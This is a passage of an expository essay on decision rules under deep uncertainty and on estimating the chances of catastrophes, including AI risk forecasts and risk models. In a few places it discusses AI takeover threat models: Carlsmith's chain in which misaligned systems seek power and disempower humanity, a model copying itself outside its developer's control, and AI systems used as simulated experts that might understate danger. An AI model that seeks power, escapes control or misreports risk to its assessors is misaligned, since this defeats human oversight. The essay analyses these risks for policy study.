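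Other economists say that real uncertainty, where no probabilities can be assigned, does not exist, because people's choices always reveal probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strangers also imply probabilities, but that this does not show the dogs never face real uncertainty. He concedes that complete ignorance of the odds is rare, and that regulators can often put the probability of a danger between, say, 1% and 5%.

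Sunstein's own test is how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much a government would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology would bring somewhere between a $2 billion yearly gain and a $10 million yearly loss. Maximin would lead to a ban, which makes little sense if the country can easily afford to lose $10 million. He also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing one or two of them and have nothing left for a very bad but not catastrophic hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

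This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, and it works when the losses are very unequal. When the losses could be large on both sides, Sunstein says no simple rule is enough and the decision requires judgement. He would then accept strong protective measures against a real catastrophe if waiting to learn more would be unwise.

According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, some people decide pessimistically because they cannot assign sharp probabilities, while others give bad outcomes more weight whether or not they have probabilities. If research supplied reliable figures, people who were pessimistic only because they lacked them could go back to using expected loss, but those who give bad outcomes extra weight would still lean towards caution.

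### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than two possible futures, and researchers at RAND developed robust decision making around 2000 for such decisions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, explains it through an early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert of whether governments should add subsidies for energy-saving technology to a carbon tax.

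Robalino and Lempert first built a computer model in which many different consumers decide how to use energy, and their decisions affect the economy and one another's later choices. They picked three candidate policies: a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They gave uncertain quantities plausible ranges instead of best guesses. The ranges allowed far too many combinations to run, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent the rest. To make the results easier to read, Robalino and Lempert varied only the five quantities that mattered most and held the others at their averages.

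They recorded every policy's regret in each future, then looked for what the bad results had in common. Adding a subsidy could work better than a tax alone if consumers differed from one another and either the new technology became cheaper at scale or people learned about it by adopting it. They also mapped which probabilities would favour which policy, much like the range from 2.4% to 50% in the invented table. The combined policy did better than the tax alone when severe climate damage and these departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

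Analysts finish by searching the futures they left out for cases that would overturn the recommendation. If they find some, they change the policies or the set of futures and start again. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), describes the same process for flood walls. Engineers test the planned walls in many possible futures, see where the walls fail, and may devise an arrangement nobody had considered.

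The search for failures is probably the most useful part of the method, even for someone who is happy to use probabilities. Ranking policies by expected loss identifies the one that is best on average. If ministers also know the conditions under which that policy fails, they can decide what to watch and what research to fund.

### Is "good enough" a sound rule?

Robust decision making mostly helps people see their options, but its developers also tend to recommend choosing by robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. In the invented table, if any loss up to 200 is good enough, safeguards and the ban both pass in both futures, but if the limit is 150, only the ban does.

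Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether comparing policies by the number of futures in which they succeed implicitly relies on probabilities. Counting each future equally looks very much like treating them all as equally likely. A policy that works in 900 out of 1,000 simulated futures seems better than one that works in 600, but the order could reverse if the analyst sampled more heavily from the conditions that suit the second policy.

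They suggest a reply for analysts who count probability estimates instead of futures. If thin evidence justifies only a range of estimates, no single estimate in the range is the correct one, so a measure over the range does not measure how likely each estimate is to be right. They are unsure how convincing this reply is. It clearly doesn't help analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

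They also ask why a policy should aim to be good enough in most futures rather than the best in most. Their answer comes from an analogy with voting, in which each probability estimate is a committee member with one vote. If 40% prefer a carbon tax and 60% prefer a tax with a subsidy, the combined policy wins. But if the committee is offered two versions of the combined policy, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the carbon tax wins. If members can instead approve every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will also approve the other, and the split does no damage. This matters for policy because anyone can divide an option into as many versions as they like.

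Minimax regret has a similar problem. Add a fourth option to the table, in which the government bans the technology and develops a substitute. This option loses 150 if the technology was harmless and 50 if it was dangerous. The smallest possible loss in the dangerous future falls from 100 to 50, so the regret for safeguards rises from 80 to 130. The largest regret is still 100 for the plain ban, and it is 150 for the substitute. Officials who follow the rule therefore switch from safeguards to the plain ban when an option they don't choose is added.

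Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard of acceptability over the regret measure that RAND's researchers normally use. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, although every policy would then score zero on regret.

Fixed standards also have a weakness, since they do not distinguish bad outcomes from much worse ones. If the acceptable limit in the original table were 50, every option would fail in the dangerous future, and carrying on, with a loss of 1,000, would count the same there as the ban, with a loss of 100. The ban would rank last because it would also fail in the harmless future. A standard for catastrophic risks needs at least a second rule for cases where every option breaches it.

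There is little practical evidence to settle these arguments, because the methods are recent and the policies are meant to work over decades or longer. Mogensen and Thorstad think the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem right, and they doubt that it is better than every other way of combining the votes.

### Plans with trigger points

A government can start with a moderate policy and commit to a stronger one if a particular warning sign appears. In the invented table, officials could require safeguards now and ban the technology if tests show that it is dangerous. Suppose this limits the loss to 120 if the technology is dangerous and leaves it at 20 if it is harmless. The largest regret falls to 20, and the plan has the lowest expected loss for any probability of danger between about 2.2% and 80%. Strict maximin would still lead to an immediate ban,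 because the plan's largest possible loss is 120 and the ban's is 100.

The benefit depends on how reliable the trigger is. If officials miss the sign, they lose 180, as they would have with safeguards alone. If they act on a false alarm, they bear the losses from both the safeguards and the ban, a total of 120, on a harmless technology. The trigger is useless if the disaster comes without warning.

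Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers. They have set levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger protections, and have committed to withholding a model that lacks them (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Mengesha warns that false alarms damage the policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed signals let harm build up. Companies also have to keep paying people to watch the indicators, or the monitoring becomes occasional.

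Mengesha finds that the triggers cover each company and each type of hazard separately, so they may not help when a cyberattack disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. Competition can also weaken the triggers. Anthropic, for example, allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without such safeguards. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios, perhaps with a bond they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would at least show in advance where the plans conflict, but it would not help anyone recognise an ambiguous signal, such as a model that has copied itself outside its developer's control but does nothing further.

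### A climate policy tested in 100 models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied minimax regret to a problem with many models and no agreement on which is right. Economists use integrated assessment models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Rennels and colleagues combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of economic damage, which gave 100 model structures.

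For each structure, they calculated the best path of emissions cuts. They still assigned probabilities to uncertain numbers within a structure, but not to the structures themselves. They then ran each of the 100 resulting policies in each of the 100 structures, recorded the 10,000 regrets, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

That policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050, earlier than about 80% of the candidates. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 futures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies, peak warming averages 2.6°C but reaches 5°C in the worst combination of policy and future. A cautious policy does best because emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as great.

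The study also includes a policy that treats all 100 structures as equally likely and maximises average welfare. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and Rennels and colleagues conclude that averaging models may lead to weaker climate policy than avoiding regret. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, because the candidate with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. A policy's average regret is the average of the best achievable welfare minus the policy's own average welfare. The first term is the same for every policy, so ranking the candidates by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average welfare. Averaging would therefore also select a policy that reaches zero in 2050 if it had to choose from the same 100 candidates. The slower policy came from a separate calculation that could use any path, so at least part of the thirty-year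 gap seems to come from the list of candidates rather than from aversion to regret.

Rennels and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their policies never change as people learn more, which removes the advantage of trigger points. Both accounts of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same earlier model and differ only in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon from the air than people emit. The study also leaves out most tipping points, such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, made most policies less strict but did not change the main findings.

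### Dividing a budget between assumptions

When the disagreement is about how to spend money, a funder can divide the budget among the competing sets of assumptions and spend each share as the supporters of that set think best. Suppose a fund has $100 million and two groups of advisers. One group counts only risks with a historical record, while the other gives the unmodelled disaster a 1 in 10 million chance each year. The invented figures below use the earlier costs per life saved and assume, for simplicity, that the last dollar does as much good as the first.

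| Expected lives saved | All on epidemics | All on the disaster | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| If only recorded risks count | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| If the disaster has a 1 in 10 million chance | 5 | 500 | 252.5 |

A funder who used minimax regret would spend 99% of the money on guarding against the disaster, because the possible regret from neglecting it is much larger. If advisers raised their claim from 500 lives to 5,000, the share would rise to 99.9%. With fixed shares, a bigger claim would not bring more money. Fixed shares would also stop one frightening hazard from using up the whole budget, as it might in Sunstein's example.

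The funder still has to decide who gets a share and how large it is. Equal shares have the same weakness as equal probabilities, since a group could split in two and claim two shares. If the funder gives larger shares to more credible assumptions, the shares start to work like probabilities. Dividing the money has a practical advantage when the first projects in a neglected field are much better than the later ones, because each group can then fund its best projects. It is less helpful for decisions about restrictions, because a government can't both ban a technology and allow it.

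### Who decides which futures count?

The main weakness of all these methods is that someone must decide which futures to include. For example, the original table could include another future in which the technology is the only way to stop a terrible pandemic. In that future, carrying on loses nothing, safeguards delay the cure and lose 1,500, and a ban loses 3,000. The worst losses are now 1,000 for carrying on, 1,500 for safeguards and 3,000 for the ban, so maximin favours carrying on. Minimax regret, which previously favoured safeguards, now favours carrying on too. Neither rule depends on how likely the pandemic is, so an advocate can change the answer by getting one extreme future included.

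Leaving a future out has an equally large effect. If officials remove the dangerous future from the original table, carrying on is the best choice under every rule. They have treated the danger as having zero probability, as did the official who dropped the unmodelled disaster from the ranking.

The climate study has the same problem even though its futures come from published research. The largest regrets occur in futures where warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. Rennels and colleagues used a version of this idea in which warming helps cold countries, and over the centuries the benefits to places such as Mongolia and Iceland grow to thousands of times the size of their economies. They considered this unreasonable and capped the gains at five times a country's normal output.

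Futures left out of an analysis could matter as much as those included. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews a study in which adding five interacting tipping points to a standard model raised the estimated cost of emitting one more tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. Cai also cites the economist Martin Weitzman's proposed damage estimate, in which 6°C of warming destroys half of world output. That scenario is not one of the study's five tipping points.

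Supporters of precaution try to exclude far-fetched futures with a plausibility test. Gardiner wants threats to be realistic, and Sunstein assumes that even the strong precautionary principle requires some scientific support. The test is necessary because nobody can prove that a precaution won't itself lead to catastrophe. But calling a future too implausible to include is a judgement about its probability, even if nobody gives a number. A wider search would find some futures that had been missed, but people would still have to judge whether each was plausible enough to include.

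The judgement can at least be coarse. Officials can calculate the table with and without a disputed future, and if the choice stays the same, they don't need to argue about that future. If the choice changes, they can work out a break-even probability for the future. Suppose they agree that, leaving the pandemic aside, the technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Safeguards then have a lower expected loss than carrying on unless the chance of the pandemic future is above about 4%.

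## How far probabilities for unprecedented disasters can be trusted

A break-even probability is useful only if someone can judge whether the real chance is above or below it. For a disaster that has never happened, people base that judgement on smaller events, on a model of how the disaster would unfold, or on opinion. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of such disasters, covering 13 kinds of hazard, to see how researchers had reached them. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the figure came at least partly from opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or formal argument.

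They rated each method on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the little evidence there is), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports doubt), accessibility (how easily a small research group can use it) and utility (how much the results help people who make policy). The ratings are informal judgements. Some of them were:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
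| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

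The risk analyst Seth Baum replied to Beard and colleagues' review in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He points out that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use, and concludes that there are no shortcuts. But some difficult methods also rate poorly. Weighting experts by their past accuracy is hard, and Beard and colleagues rated it no better than low-to-medium on any criterion.

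Baum's other criticism is that most of the studies in the review estimate the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war or an eruption, without estimating how much harm would follow. An existential catastrophe is an event whose harm passes some threshold, so its probability depends on both. If nuclear war had a 1% chance each year and one war in ten would end civilisation, the yearly chance of collapse would be 0.1%. An analyst who thought that only one war in a thousand would do so would get 0.001%.

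### Extrapolating from smaller events

The simplest method is to count past events and work out a yearly rate. For a disaster larger than any on record, researchers assume that the frequency of events falls with their size along some curve, and extend that curve. Beard and colleagues cite one study that used a power law for deaths from biological attacks and another that used an exponential curve for deaths from influenza pandemics.

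The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Suppose that an accident killing at least 1,000 people happens once in ten years, and one killing at least 10,000 happens once in a hundred. A power law and an exponential curve can both fit these two rates exactly. On the power law, every tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident ten times rarer, so one that killed at least a billion people would happen about once in ten million years. On the exponential curve, every additional 9,000 deaths makes an accident ten times rarer, so the expected wait would be a number of years with more than 100,000 digits.

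Real estimates have the same problem. One researcher compared his estimate of the probability of an extreme solar storm with a colleague's and could conclude only that the chance was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Short records also make these probabilities less reliable. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth once in 250 years on average, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a given century, so an estimate based on a hundred-year record would probably be too low. Including asteroids that narrowly missed gives a better estimate.

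AI has not caused any smaller extinctions that could be counted, so *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses other comparisons. One group treats AI as a newly superintelligent species and draws on what humans did to other animals, including the share of land humans use and the decline in wildlife. The resulting estimates ranged from less than 1 in 10 billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was about 6%, but their weighted geometric mean, which a single tiny estimate pulls down much further, was 0.014%. The choice of average therefore changed the answer by a factor of more than 400, and it is a separate uncertainty whether AI resembles a species at all.

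### Multiplying a chain of steps

Researchers can also split an unprecedented disaster into steps that have precedents and multiply the probabilities of those steps. They have to estimate each step's probability given that all the earlier steps have happened.

The dispute over altered influenza viruses is the best-known failure of this method. The virologist Ron Fouchier had modified a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby wanted a moratorium on such work. Both sides used the two-step calculation described earlier, in which a laboratory infection is followed by a failure of biosecurity. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a probability as high as 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did the research, while Fouchier's estimate was more than ten million times lower.

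Much of the gap came from disagreement about which history was relevant. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on records of infections in other high-security laboratories. Fouchier replied that safety standards had risen since, and that his own laboratory took additional precautions. The effects of such adjustments multiply, so if an analyst credits a laboratory with three further safeguards, each stopping 99% of what gets past the others, the estimate falls by a factor of a million. That is right only if the safeguards fail independently, an assumption that was wrong for the factory's three safety valves.

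Each side also had a stake in the answer, since Fouchier did the research and his critics were campaigning against it. Using the same formula did not correct for this.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument about AI is a longer chain of six steps, and he estimated a probability for each over the period to 2070. The table gives his original figures and the result of moving the first five by ten percentage points each.

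| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
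| This grows until humanity has lost power altogether | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12%** |

Few people could say confidently whether the probability of the third step should be 30%, 40% or 50%. Changing that step alone to 50% raises the total only to 6.4%, but changing all five gives totals that differ by a factor of more than six. Carlsmith raised his total to above 10% in 2022.

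Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also bias the estimate downwards. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. The result also covers just one route to disaster, so it leaves out others, such as a person deliberately using AI to build a weapon. But someone who finds every step plausible because together they make a good story may overestimate the probability of each.

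Reviewers who put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's steps reached overall estimates from well below 1% to above 50%. In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned his argument into an interactive model that lets people enter their own figures and see which ones affect the result most. Two people who disagree can use it to find the step they disagree on, but they still need evidence from outside the model to decide who is right.

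### Fault trees and networks

An analyst can use a fault tree for a disaster with several possible causes, starting from the failure and working backwards. If several things must all go wrong, their chances multiply. If any one of them is enough, their chances roughly add, provided they are small. Suppose a reactor core overheats if it loses its cooling water and the emergency pumps then fail. If the chance of losing the water is 1 in 1,000 a year and the chance of the pumps then failing is 1 in 100, the chance of overheating this way is 1 in 100,000 a year. If an unrelated fault could also overheat the core, with a chance of 2 in 100,000 a year, the total is about 3 in 100,000 a year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 1975 American reactor study as the first large-scale use of the method.

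A fault tree leaves out any cause that its author didn't think of. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of events that might lead to an existential catastrophe, it included a category for causes missing from its list. One member found it funny that this category was among the most probable, "despite having really tried to catalog everything". Engineers know a reactor's components well enough that its fault tree omits fairly few causes, but Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can specify all the ways general-purpose AI systems might fail.

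Bayesian networks extend fault trees to causes that influence one another. The analyst supplies each event's probability under every combination of its causes, so shared causes no longer distort the answer. This can require many estimates, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't represent loops, such as attackers changing their methods because defenders have changed theirs. By 2020, Beard and colleagues had found nobody who had used a network to study existential risk directly. Researchers have since proposed one for AI-enabled cyberattacks, but most of its probabilities would have to come from experts.

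### Asking experts

Averaging many opinions works if people's errors are independent, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Experts on the same subject often read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they may share an error that averaging cannot remove.

The interviewer can also influence experts' answers. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that would kill a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He pointed to other natural catastrophes, challenged them to name a fundamental reason why disease was different, and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. After that, only one still called such an outbreak impossible. Beard and colleagues present this as a way to get better answers. It may have improved them, but the change also shows how much an expert's answer can depend on the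 conversation.

The wording of a question can have a large effect on forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. A machine that could do every task could also do every job, so the two dates should be close together.

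The researcher who has led these surveys argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. A well-run survey is good evidence of what AI researchers think, but it doesn't show that they are in a position to know. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy view whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

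The estimate also depends on how experts' answers are combined. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI and the chance that it would then kill everyone. The first says 90% and 1%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 10%. Multiplying the median answers, 50% and 10%, gives 5%. But multiplying each expert's two answers first gives 0.9%, 25% and 1%, and the median of those is 1%.

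Beard and colleagues recommended replacing simple surveys on AI with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this technique with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continued.

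That result is less alarming than it sounds beside most extinction estimates, because the threshold was much lower. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion or did great intangible damage, for instance to democratic norms or privacy. The results are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85%. They overlap, so the experts would presumably defend a lower figure. People may assign too much probability to each risk when they estimate the risks separately, as with the causes of unnatural death.

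### What the forecasting tournament settled

Forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy and let them argue before they give a final answer. The largest on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be persuasive as well as accurate.

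In this tournament, the median forecast for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. Some participants complained afterwards that many people had made little effort, so the gap may have persisted because the discussion was poor.

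*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI and had them work through the subject in depth. The worried group ended at a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, ended at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

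They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or other severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so part of the dispute is about timing. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions designed to be more informative.

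Some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared later forecasts with 18 months of progress and also found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, while experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

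These errors are evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates, because slow AI progress is one reason to expect no catastrophe this century. However, a forecaster who misjudges how quickly AI improves can still be right about its effects. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. The record is a reason to raise the low estimates, but it isn't enough to determine by how much.

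The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a rough idea of how much the expected speed of AI progress affects forecasts. In May and June 2026, experts on its panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI progress was slow until 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. If the tournament's superforecasters had assumed slow progress, the same fivefold correction would raise their 0.38% for extinction to about 2%. That is close to the tournament experts' original 3%, but any of those experts who had also expected slower progress would have to raise their forecasts too.

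### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now make such forecasts too. The project that Harford discusses, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), began in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how four leading AI models search the web each week, choose what to read and submit probabilities with short reasons. The published figure is the median of the four. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, which the table compares with the human forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills at least about a tenth of humanity.

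| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median estimate for 2100 was lower in 2026 than in 2022, although AI had improved faster than most of them expected. This is most likely because different people were answering slightly different questions. If so, the choice of experts can affect the estimate more than four years of evidence does.

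The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford gives the combined figure as less than 5%, perhaps because the weekly results had changed by the time he looked. One advantage he sees is that the project also forecasts much smaller losses of money and life. People can observe these losses, which may provide some evidence about the larger risks.

AI forecasters have a good record on ordinary questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they are now statistically level with skilled human forecasters on a standard benchmark, and that in August they held five of the top ten places in a public tournament. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists kinds of question on which they have done worse or remain unproven. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what would happen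 if something else happened first, they did significantly worse. AI and human forecasters have also both underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

Both weaknesses matter for AIRO, which makes conditional forecasts about AI. In one forecast, assuming unusually fast progress over the next six months raises the models' estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Relying on that number would be unwise. The four models were also trained on much of the same text and can find the same published forecasts online, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people working separately.

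### Building a risk model for AI

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published models of the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom worked on the models, explain the method. The modellers choose representative attacks and, instead of asking for a single number, split each into the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that each stage succeeds and the damage if the whole attack succeeds. Historical data supply starting values for a world without AI assistance.

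The modellers then estimate how much AI changes each value. They use scores from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of how well AI systems can hack, but the scores don't measure how much more often real attacks will succeed. Experts estimate that from the scores, and so do AI models playing the part of experts, which are cheaper to use. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the range of estimates to produce a range for the yearly damage.

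Small increases in several factors can multiply to produce a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four figures by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to roughly $100 million a year.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published open questions about such models, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists. One is how to handle correlated values. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most models treat the two abilities as independent. Five values form ten pairs that might be related, and ten values form 45, so a more detailed model needs many more judgements that nobody can check. Some participants doubted that the extra detail was worth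 it.

Participants also disagreed about simulated experts. These are plentiful, and some studies have found that their estimates track those of human experts, but they come from the same kind of system that the risk model is meant to assess. A capable system might even have reasons to understate the danger. Risk models that cover only a few attacks are also incomplete, so their totals are best read as lower bounds. The gaps are larger for loss of control, because there is no agreed list of the steps involved.

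Validating these models is the hardest problem, because a full test would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen. Workshop participants suggested checking parts of the models instead. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI system helps novices with a hacking task and compare the result with the figure in the model. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. Laws already call for this kind of risk modelling, but the field has not agreed on what would make a model good enough.

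### Agreement, accuracy and openness

Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and treating agreement between them as a reason for confidence. This is sensible if the models are different enough. Two models that take their inputs from the same experts could agree closely and both be badly wrong.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it puts a minimum on the error. In the follow-up study, one group estimated 0.12% and the other 20%, about 167 times as high. If there is a correct figure, at least one group is wrong by a factor of about 13 (the square root of 167) or more. For the influenza estimates, the same reasoning gives a minimum error of more than 3,000 times.

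Waiting for the outcome will reveal little about whose forecast was closer. If 2030 passes without an AI catastrophe, the evidence will favour someone who forecast 0.47% over someone who forecast 5% by only about 1.05 to 1. More likely events provide a better test. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Accuracy on questions like that would show who understands how AI accidents and attacks begin, but not whether those events would grow to kill everyone. Beard and colleagues add that superforecasters' advantage shrinks considerably on forecasts more than about a year ahead.

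Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate lets critics correct individual inputs, even when the estimate is poor. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and revise the assumption when something changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI system. They would share some details of attacks only with trusted bodies, because a precise model of how to cause a disaster could help someone cause it. Beard and colleagues recommend following the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident it is in that judgement. An official who read "1%, low confidence" would at least know not to treat the figure as if it were based on fifty years of records.

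Baum argues that a number matters only when it would change a decision, and an error of a factor of 13 sometimes wouldn't. The programme described earlier cost $1 billion a year to protect a country of 340 million. For simplicity, this example assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone. Spread evenly to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000 a year and the worried group's 20% is about 1 in 400. If the programme removed half the risk, it would be worth its cost whenever the annual risk was above 1 in 1.7 million, so both groups should support it. If it removed only 1%, the threshold would be 1 in 34,000, and they would disagree. For a programme like this, studying how well it works might do more to settle the disagreement than another round of forecasts.

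## Whether a very low calculated risk settles the matter

Forecasts of an AI disaster are high enough to argue about, but scientists have calculated very low chances for some other dangers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that such a low figure often shouldn't end the discussion. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, and it can't allow for a flaw that the scientists missed.

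With X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall chance of disaster is the chance that the argument is sound times the chance of disaster if it is, plus the chance that the argument fails times the chance of disaster if it does.

Suppose a report calculates a 1 in a billion chance of disaster. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. For this reader, the chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under 1 in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 1 in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the report had called the disaster impossible, the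 reader's total would still be 1 in a million.

If the calculated risk had been 10%, the same doubts would hardly have changed the answer. A hidden flaw can also make a report overstate a danger, but a figure of 1 in a billion can be too high by only a tiny amount.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues base their rough failure rate on retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. One statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, since journals fail to retract many flawed papers.

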